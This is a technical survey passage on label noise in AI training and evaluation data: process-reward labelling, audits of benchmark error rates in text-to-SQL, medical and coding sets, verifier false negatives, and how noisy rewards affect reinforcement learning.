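A step's Monte Carlo label depends on which model continues it, even though the step's soundness does not. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* measured this with seven sampling models on PRM800K's test data. The models' hard labels agreed with the human ones on 61% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did not always agree more often, since a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed on 63% of steps and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion on 66.5%.

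The paper's remedy has two stages. In the labelling stage, a language model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation corrected the step under test. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the training stage, the developer trains a reward model on the resulting labels and uses it to score every step again. The developer replaces a label with the score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, then retrains and repeats this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

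The experiment used 128,000 solutions with about a million steps and a 7-billion-parameter model. The main result was a 27-point gain in F1 on ProcessBench, where F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a correct one. The paper also reports these two accuracies separately, and their averages over the four subsets show where the gain came from.

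| Training labels | First error found in flawed solutions | Correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| Later self-corrections discounted | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| Iterative relabelling added | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from catching more errors. If accuracy on correct solutions had not changed, the average F1 would still have reached about 57. On olympiad problems, that accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%, so the final model still marks a step as wrong in about four out of ten correct solutions.

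Discounting self-corrections was unlikely to help sound steps much, because it only turns successes into failures and so can lower a label but never raise one. It could even harm a sound step if only one of its eight continuations succeeds and the language model mistakes a routine double-check in that continuation for a correction. The step would then lose its only success.

Iterative relabelling can help. If a sound step has the label 0 and the reward model scores it at 0.9, the label becomes 0.9. But the reward model learned from the same labels, so when most sound steps of some kind are labelled wrong, its scores will tend to agree with those labels and leave them unchanged. The paper assumes that few labels are still wrong by this stage, but labels made with the same sampling model and judge as the training data matched human labels on only 69% of PRM800K's test steps.

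The base-3 example doesn't show which stage corrected the score for the second conversion. The paper credits iterative relabelling, but the score had already risen from 40 to 91 after the labelling stage, and was 89 after relabelling. Discounting cannot raise a label, so the improvement must have come by chance or indirectly, through better labels on other steps.

The practical benefit is also modest so far. When the final reward model chose among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, it chose correctly 75.9% of the time on average, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer. The paper did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning.

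### Other ways to limit the damage

Ding and colleagues adjust each label for the question's difficulty by dividing the share of successful continuations by the share of the model's full attempts that solve the question, capping the result at 1. If the model solves a question in 20% of full attempts and also succeeds in 20% of continuations from a sound step, the step's label rises from 0.2 to 1. If all eight continuations from a step failed, its label stays at 0. Ding and colleagues also leave out questions that the model rarely solves. This removes many of the worst labels, and probably many questions with wrong reference answers, but leaves few hard problems for training the reward model.

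Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the 72-billion-parameter judge agree on where the first error is, or that there isn't one. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on them was about as good as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. If a sound step is labelled wrong because all eight samples from it failed, the filter removes it from the data as long as the judge recognises it as sound. The same happens when a sound step is labelled wrong because the reference answer is wrong, provided the judge doesn't rely on that answer.

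Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, start from copied outcomes and give the model somewhere to put its doubts. For each step, it divides its probability between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer". The loss for a step labelled "wrong" is

$$-\log(p_{\text{wrong}} + \beta\, p_{\text{buffer}})$$

where β is 1 with probability $p_{\text{buffer}}$ and 0 otherwise. (If the buffer always counted, the model could put everything there and learn nothing.) Take a sound step in a failed solution, with probabilities of 0.3 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.6 for the buffer. The loss is 0.36 when the buffer counts and 2.30 when it doesn't, so the buffer softens the effect of the bad label.

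But the loss still lowers the probability of "right", and the evaluation uses only that probability. Sun and colleagues got their best F1 by flagging every step for which it was below 0.9, so a sound step that ends up in the buffer is still flagged. Their average F1 was 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's own step labels, but the share of correct olympiad solutions that passed fell from 94% to 68%. The gain came mainly from giving the last step more weight. In a test on a fifth of the data, the random buffer raised F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and tripling the last step's weight raised it to 49.1. With a weight of five, F1 fell to 35.9.

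Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also use only outcomes, but their model learns which steps to blame. It estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, and its prediction for the whole solution averages these estimates, with weights proportional to $\exp(p_t/\alpha)$. Suppose a failed solution has four steps with estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The two sound steps together get less than 2% of the weight when α is 0.2, but 31% when α is 1, the value used in the main experiments. Jia and colleagues note that a high α may lead the model to misjudge the correct early steps of a failed solution, but a very low one puts nearly all the weight on a single step and slows learning about the others.

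They also tested the method with noisy labels by replacing 5% to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled "correct". At 20%, F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This test did not cover the opposite error, a sound solution labelled "wrong", which is the one that matters here. That would be a harder test because the method assumes that a failed solution contains at least one bad step, so it would have to mark a good step as bad.

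The olympiad subset of ProcessBench allows a rough comparison. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they were trained on different amounts of data.

| Source of the labels | First error found in flawed solutions | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 36% | 87% |
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 13% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 7% | 94% |
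| Monte Carlo with both noise-aware stages | 36% | 61% |
| Monte Carlo adjusted for difficulty | 44% | 48% |
| Monte Carlo where a judge agrees | 56% | 86% |
| Copied outcomes with a buffer | 27% | 68% |
| Copied outcomes with learned blame | 15% | 86% |

The last column is informative only alongside the one before it, because a model that never flags anything would pass every correct solution. Only the models trained on human labels or on labels confirmed by a judge passed over 80% of correct solutions and still found more than a third of the errors. If the main concern is that correct reasoning gets penalised, confirming labels with a judge is the best-supported fix here, but it needs a large judge that is usually right.

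### Errors inserted on purpose

Another approach is to insert an error deliberately, so that nobody has to find it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build a chain of logical deductions and verify each one with a symbolic prover. They then corrupt one step, for example by treating "either A or B, but not both" as "A or B". For most error types, the prover confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. They recompute the later steps as if the false conclusion were true and translate the chain into ordinary language. The steps before the error are sound by construction, and the method uses no sampling model or answer key that could wrongly mark them as incorrect.

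The labels still depend on what counts as an error. About 6% of the 20,000 training examples contain a "redundant" step, a valid deduction that repeats an earlier one, and this step is labelled "wrong". Every step after the inserted error is also labelled wrong. In one example, a step relies on a fact that the chain has not yet derived. That step and the two after it are all labelled wrong, although they reach the same conclusions as in the correct chain and the last one gives the right final answer.

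When the trained models chose among eight answers on seven logic benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Transfer to mathematics was weak, with an F1 of 19.2 on ProcessBench, up from 4.1 before training. Chi and Wang do not report that score separately for flawed and correct solutions, so it is unclear whether the model penalises fewer correct steps. The errors also come from fixed templates. The method needs problems a prover can handle, which excludes much of the reasoning developers want to score.

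## Measuring how many labels are wrong

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can estimate how many by checking a sample of them. This is more direct than measuring a judge's accuracy on held-out examples, which is a poor guide because the held-out labels usually come from the same annotators and contain the same kinds of error.

### How to audit a set of labels

An audit has five steps:

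1. Draw a random sample from all the labels, including those that nobody has questioned.
2. Have a reviewer solve each item without seeing its label. Someone who reads `> 10` beside "at least 10 flights" may accept it without thinking about airlines with exactly ten.
3. Compare the reviewer's answer with the label. For SQL, this means running both queries on data that could tell them apart.
4. Give each mismatch to a second reviewer, who decides whether the label, the first reviewer or the question is at fault. The second reviewer should also solve some of the matching items, since the first reviewer and the label can share a mistake.
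5. Report the error rate with an interval, and the number of items that nobody could settle.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, followed much of this procedure for BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark with large real-world databases. They drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks in its development set at random and found 68 faulty ones, or 34%. If $\hat p$ is the share found and $n$ is the sample size, an approximate 95% interval is

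$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here the interval is 0.34 ± 0.066, so the rate for the whole set is probably between 27% and 41%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. Two PhD students judged each task independently. They agreed on 86% of a larger set of 298 tasks that included the whole sample, and two professors settled the disagreements. The students also judged the reference query directly instead of writing their own first, which makes an error easier to overlook.

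*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes how labelling agents recomputed the answers to 1,047 test questions in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. The agents reached a clear majority on 887 questions. Their answer differed from the recorded one by more than 5% on 220 of these, and on another 66 they concluded that no answer applied. At least 27.3% of the 1,047 labels are therefore likely to be wrong, close to the 26.6% from an earlier audit in the same project. If the labels for the 160 questions the agents could not settle were all wrong too, the rate would be 42.6%.

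An audit that finds no errors needs an interval as well. If 3% of labels are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

If a reviewer finds no wrong labels in a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a sample of $n$ labels with no errors found, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 labels. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and finds none in 100 labels can only rule out rates above about 3.7%.

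The limit also applies only to the dataset as a whole. In the earlier example of 10,000 preference pairs, 500 depend on a boundary phrase, and 300 of those have reversed labels. A random sample of 100 would contain about five such pairs, three of them wrong, so the auditor would find an error rate of about 3%, which looks harmless. An auditor who suspects one kind of item should sample it separately. In this example, checking twenty of the boundary-phrase pairs would be enough to show a serious problem.

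An auditor who doesn't know in advance how many items to check can use a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid even if the auditor recomputes it after every item and stops once it is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on 30,908 relabelled photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, of which 8.09% had a wrong label. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points required reviewing about 1,400 to 1,500 images. The formula above gives a little over 700 for a sample of fixed size, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubled the number of images to review.

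### Why disputed items overstate the rate

Auditing only the items where models disagree with the label finds errors quickly. However, wrong labels are more common among these items than in the dataset as a whole, because a model can fail on an item either because the item is hard or because the label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label, the figure was 61%. Guo relates the two rates by

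$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\theta$ is the error rate among the disputed items, $\pi$ is the rate overall, $f$ is the share of items that are disputed and $c$ is the share of all wrong labels that fall among them. With $\theta$ = 61%, $\pi$ = 11.1% and $f$ = 3.8%, $c$ is about 21%. The disputed images overstate the error rate more than fivefold, yet they contain only about a fifth of the errors.

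The same caution applies to a widely quoted figure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks audited, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. But the audit covered only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 16%. The true rate could be higher, depending on how many of the unaudited tasks are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement.

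An auditor can still start with disputed items, provided the audit also samples the undisputed ones and weights each group by its size. *SynthAVE* (2026) does this for a set of e-commerce labels. The labellers disagreed on 11.1% of items, where the error rate was 66.8%, and agreed on the rest, where it was 2.37%:

$$0.111 \times 66.8\% + 0.889 \times 2.37\% \approx 9.5\%$$

After an expert corrected the disputed labels, the estimated error rate was 2.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.3%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the expert as always right and the error rate among unanimous labels as exactly zero. Finding no errors in a sample of unanimous labels doesn't show that all of them are correct.

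### The 2026 audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports some of the highest error rates in the field. In BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) had annotation errors. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much longer queries, 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) had errors. The paper sorts the errors into four types.

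| Error type | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | `BETWEEN` includes the end points, but the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or schema | A question about schools lacks the filter that separates schools from districts | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong domain knowledge | "K-12" stands for grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
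| Ambiguous question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Some examples have several errors, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76. Misreadings of the data were the most common type of error in both benchmarks. A reviewer who compares only the question and the query will miss most of these, because they show up only when someone explores the database.

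For this reason, Jin and Zhu built SAR-Agent, a reviewing agent that runs on o3. It receives the question, any accompanying notes, the reference query and the schema. It writes a small query to test one aspect of the reference, runs it on the database, and uses the result to choose the next test. After at most 30 rounds, it writes a report on whether the reference is correct and whether the question is clear. The review cost on average $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0.

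Two researchers independently checked every example that the agent flagged, and the whole team of four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. On BIRD, the researchers confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 flags. The later search and an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise added 35 errors, so the agent missed at least 13% of the known errors. On Spider 2.0, the researchers confirmed 70 of 79 flags and found six more errors.

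The researchers did not systematically review the examples that the agent passed, so these rates may be too low. They may also be too high, because the researchers read the agent's case against each reference before judging it. An ambiguous question also counts as an error, even if the reference answer fits one reasonable reading of it.

A random sample avoids the first problem. To study rankings, Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 examples from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. The interval for that rate is 38% to 58%, compared with 27% to 41% for the sample that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Jin and Zhu's stricter standard probably explains much of it, since they revised examples for up to three rounds to reach agreement with SAR-Agent. Zhou and colleagues list other audits of BIRD with rates from 7% to just over 50%, and attribute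 the variation to differences in method and in what counts as an error.

More human review doesn't necessarily remove the errors. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found. Training data have errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 62% for a text-to-SQL sample from BIRD's training set.

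Jin and Zhu then ran 16 open-source text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions of their 100 examples. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. The agents moved five places on average and nine at most. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. The rank correlation between the original 100 examples and the full development set was 0.85, so an unusual sample doesn't explain the change.

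The exact rankings mean little, because a single example changes an agent's score by a full percentage point. With 16 agents, the correlation of 0.32 has a rough 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7. Fairer scoring is only part of the explanation, because Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 questions and 17 sets of notes, which gave the agents clearer instructions the second time.

Individual queries give stronger evidence that the wrong references penalised sound work. On 12 examples, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's grade from wrong to right, and Jin and Zhu judged 11 of the original rejections to be false negatives. In five of the 12, the annotator had left out the keyword `DISTINCT` and so counted duplicates. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two examples after the correction because it had made the same mistake as the annotator.

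### Auditing the comparison

The program that compares answers with the references also needs a separate audit, for example by checking how many of the outputs it rejects are correct. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker for mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each problem in a dataset of just over 250,000. Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that were in the right format. Two language models then re-examined each rejected response, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct.

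The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of all responses, but the figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, is probably much lower. The checker accepted at most about 774,000 of the roughly one million responses. If all of those were correct, the false-negative rate would be about 10%, and it would be higher if fewer were.

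Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with 199. This suggests that the two models rarely called a wrong answer correct, but the check doesn't measure how many correct answers they missed. Some cases depend on how strict the comparison should be. Most of the examples are clear, such as "1000" for "10³" or "k < −5" for the same range in interval notation. But the paper also accepts "1.3%" for "1.27%", which a teacher might well mark wrong.

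The rate also depends on the problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 hard questions, false negatives averaged about 20% of all responses. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) finds verifier errors without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, and has the verifier compare it with the original. The two are equivalent by construction, so any rejection must be a false negative. The method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, can also find false positives. If the verifier accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning, such as one that adds 1 to a number, it must be wrong.

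Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. The share of equivalent rewrites that the verifiers accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, scored 53.8% and 79.9% and disagreed on about half of all the equivalent pairs. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle, so the four scores come from somewhat different tests. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

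Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, which could accept a fraction but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. A developer can fix this by cleaning up the answers before comparing them.

Another verifier, which tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn, could not process 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and so gave no verdict on them, but it accepted all the others. In the reverse test, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The threshold is 10,000 because the verifier allows a relative error of 0.01%, and one is 0.01% of 10,000. A developer could not infer this threshold from the test's overall false-positive rate of 16%.

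The same method works for the airline query. Flight counts are whole numbers, so `count(*) > 9` means the same as `count(*) >= 10`, and a comparison that treats them as different is faulty. Accepting `> 10` as a match for `>= 10` is certainly a false positive. A developer can run both tests without looking at any model outputs.

These tests don't measure how often a verifier will make mistakes in training, because models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. They also can't detect a wrong reference answer. If the answer key lists 1212 but the right answer is 1202, "1212." is still equivalent to the reference, so a good verifier accepts it.

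### Tools that flag suspect labels

Reviewing every label by hand usually costs too much, so developers use models to choose which ones to check. The simplest method is to have several models solve each item and flag the label if most of their answers differ from it. Confident learning, which some label-checking software uses, flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability.

Zhou and colleagues found that a majority vote of four leading models flagged 88% of the wrong labels in their random sample of 200 BIRD tasks, and 71% of its flags were right. Their own system, SALUS, also learns which models to trust on which kinds of query. It flagged 91% of the wrong labels, 81% of its flags were right, and it cost about three cents per task.

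A developer can turn such flags into an estimate of the error rate if a manually reviewed sample shows how reliable they are. Let $h$ be the share of wrong labels that the tool flags and $a$ the share of correct labels that it flags. If it flags a share $d$ of the whole dataset, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{d - a}{h - a}$$

SALUS flagged 31.4% of the tasks in Spider's development set, which includes the faulty airline query. In a reviewed sample of 200, it flagged 93% of the wrong labels and 9% of the correct ones. The estimated share of wrong labels, corrected for those two rates, is (0.314 − 0.09) / (0.93 − 0.09), or about 27%, with an interval of 21% to 33%.

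These tools miss errors that the flagging models share. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will agree on a wrong answer at most 1.5% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' errors are correlated, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provide only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

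Agreement between models cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating error rates from agreement alone usually assume independent errors and fail when models share errors. SALUS, for example, found 127 of 134 incorrect queries in a test set, but only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data, because all its models query the same flawed tables.

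Using a model trained on the suspect labels to find errors is riskier still. In the example of the 500 boundary-phrase pairs, 60% of the labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them learns to prefer the worse answer. It would pass the 300 wrong labels and flag the 200 correct ones, and a developer who "corrected" the flagged labels would make all 500 wrong. To guard against this, people can review a random sample of the labels that the tool did not flag, solving each item before they see its label or the tool's answer.

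### Published error rates

The rates below have different denominators, so you can't use them to rank the datasets by quality. The figures for PRM800K and for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which took them from other work.

| Data | Type of error | Rate | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Faulty query, notes or question | 52.8% (263 of 498) | Agent's flags checked by experts, plus known and recurring errors (Jin and Zhu) |
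| Spider 2.0-Snow | Same | 62.8% (76 of 121) | Agent's flags checked by experts, plus recurring errors (Jin and Zhu) |
| BIRD development set | Same | 34% (68 of 200) | Random sample, two reviewers (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Spider development set | Same | About 27% | Model flags, adjusted using a reviewed sample (Zhou and colleagues) |
| MedCalc test set | Wrong answer | At least 27.3% of 1,047 | Answers recomputed by agents (*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*) |
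| ImageNet validation set | Wrong class | 11.1% | Full relabelling by people (Guo) |
| PRM800K | Wrong step label | About 20% | Cited by Gupta and Joshi |
| HumanEval | Wrong reference solution | 11% | Cited by Gupta and Joshi |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests or task description | 59.4% of 138 disputed tasks | Expert review of tasks that a model often failed (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Broken task | About 30% | Audit by the developer (OpenAI) |
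| Responses rejected by Prime Verifier | Correct answer rejected | 38.5% of 226,000 rejections | Agreement of two language models (Xu and colleagues) |
| Four mathematics verifiers | Equivalent answer not accepted | 4.8% to 46.2% | Metamorphic testing (Xin) |

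## How much label noise training tolerates, and what statistical correction repairs

Audits have found errors in more than half of the examples in some text-to-SQL datasets, yet developers still train useful models on such data. Researchers disagree about how much such errors harm training. In some experiments, reinforcement learning is barely affected when 40% of the rewards are wrong, while in others it loses accuracy at 10%. Much of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters introduced the errors.

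### Flipped rewards

The best-known case for tolerance of label noise is *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward for every output on a random share of the questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. The model started at about 5% accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Training failed at 50%, when the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right.

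The loss is small partly because the model depended little on the labels. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answer and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the outputs grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% therefore came from abilities the model already had. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the labels on 30% of questions were flipped.

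Some of Qwen's tolerance for label noise may also come from having seen the test problems in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

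The design also made label noise easier to tolerate because few questions came up twice. The 150 steps that Lv and colleagues show used 128 questions each, so they covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. Training on a smaller dataset for several passes would repeat each wrong label on every pass.

Lv and colleagues also expected that flipping the rewards of individual outputs, instead of whole questions, would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi cite contrary evidence from Plesner and colleagues, who found that flipping 10% of individual outputs lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than two.

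Lv and colleagues ran one test with trained reward models, using open-ended questions. A model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model won slightly more comparisons than one trained with a 75%-accurate reward model, a net lead of 4%. With 200 test questions, that lead could easily be chance. Training with a 65%-accurate reward model gave clearly worse results.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

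A single number summarises how much information a noisy reward carries:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

Youden's index, J, is the average reward for correct outputs minus the average reward for wrong ones. Correct outputs receive an average of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong outputs receive an average equal to the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. If J is negative, wrong outputs receive more reward than correct ones. Flipping 40% of rewards makes both error rates 0.4 and J 0.2. Flipping half of them makes J zero, and training failed at that level for Lv and colleagues.

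Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. If $p$ is the share of a model's outputs to a question that are wrong, their simplest equation for its change over training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong outputs die out, however noisy the rewards. When it is below zero, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with different amounts of artificial noise, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

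They conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. But the doubling holds only in the middle of training. If both error rates are 25%, the equation gives half the noise-free speed when half of the outputs are wrong, a third when 10% are wrong and a ninth when 1% are wrong. By the time few outputs are wrong, most of those the verifier rejects are actually correct, and they obscure the few real errors. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore end with a less accurate model.

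The type of error matters even when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the Python experiments, noise with a J of 0.3 lowered the score from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives.

The end point also changes if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its original version, as many do. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the success rate after each round of training is then

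$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{F(1-F)}}\right)}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's success rate, β is the strength of the penalty and $F$ is the share of outputs that the verifier currently accepts. (The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero.) Take a model that starts at 30% and a penalty of 0.5. With a perfect verifier it ends at almost 100%, but with both error rates at 20% it settles at about 86%, and further training doesn't help. With a penalty of 0.1 it gets close to 100% in both cases, so a weak penalty leaves the prediction of Rad and colleagues almost intact.

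### Training on answers that are really wrong

Real datasets contain wrong answers rather than flipped rewards, which are artificial errors. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its MATH-500 score came within five points of its score when trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the comparison program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

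Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set in four stages:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. Math-Verify compared each supposedly wrong answer with the list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed.
4. People inspected 100 random results, added any mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. If GPT-5 Pro listed an invalid answer, the worst it could do was remove a usable wrong label. The process removed 16.4% of the answers and left 12,769 problems. The 16.4% is hard to reconcile with the first check, because if that share of the answers were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. Some correct answers may remain among the wrong labels, which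 would make the measured harm too low.

Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes over wrong answers. Compared with the same model trained on correct answers, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the American mathematics competitions AIME and AMC. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, worked at least about as well as training it on the wrong answers. Training on random numbers as answers was far worse, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

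The harm grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. At 50%, the model was a little over three points behind on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues reported a 3.8-point loss with 40% of questions flipped, so the two papers' results are much closer than their conclusions.

Accuracy on a single attempt understates the damage. When Zhu and Kang let the models try each problem several times, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. It also wrote shorter solutions. Its average training reward was nevertheless 149% higher than that of the model trained on correct answers, so the run with wrong labels would look better judged by reward alone. The reward was higher because the wrong answers came from the same model's earlier mistakes and were easy for it to reproduce, which Zhu and Kang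 call a "confirmation bias loop".

To test natural errors, they took 600 random examples from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example, another checked it, and the two repeated this until the correction passed. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original set and on the corrected set, with ten passes over each. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original set.

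The test set was BIRD Mini-Dev with 161 corrections by Arcwise. Jin and Zhu found 263 faulty examples in the same set, so some of the scoring was probably still wrong. Such errors could change the size of the gap, but a consistent loss across five models is strong evidence that the original labels did harm.

### Labels that match the model's own mistakes

Calculating J separately for each question explains part of the difference between a flipped reward and a wrong answer. When the recorded answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct output, so the false-negative rate is 1. The false-positive rate is the share $m$ of the model's wrong outputs that match the recorded answer, so $J = 1 - m - 1 = -m$.

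| Reward on one question | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | All | None | 1 |
| Wrong label that the model never produces | None | None | 0 |
| Wrong label that matches 30% of the model's wrong outputs | None | 30% | −0.3 |
| Flipped reward | None | All | −1 |

By this measure a flip is the worst case, but it rewards every mistake equally. Flips on different questions rarely reinforce the same faulty reasoning, so their effects can partly cancel. By contrast, a wrong label rewards one specific mistake each time the question comes up, and if other labels contain the same kind of mistake, their effects add up.

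A critic can give only two verdicts, so any wrong label on its work is a flip. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, J is $1 - 2e$, the factor already derived for critics. The results of Lv and colleagues are therefore relevant to critics only if the wrong labels occur at random.

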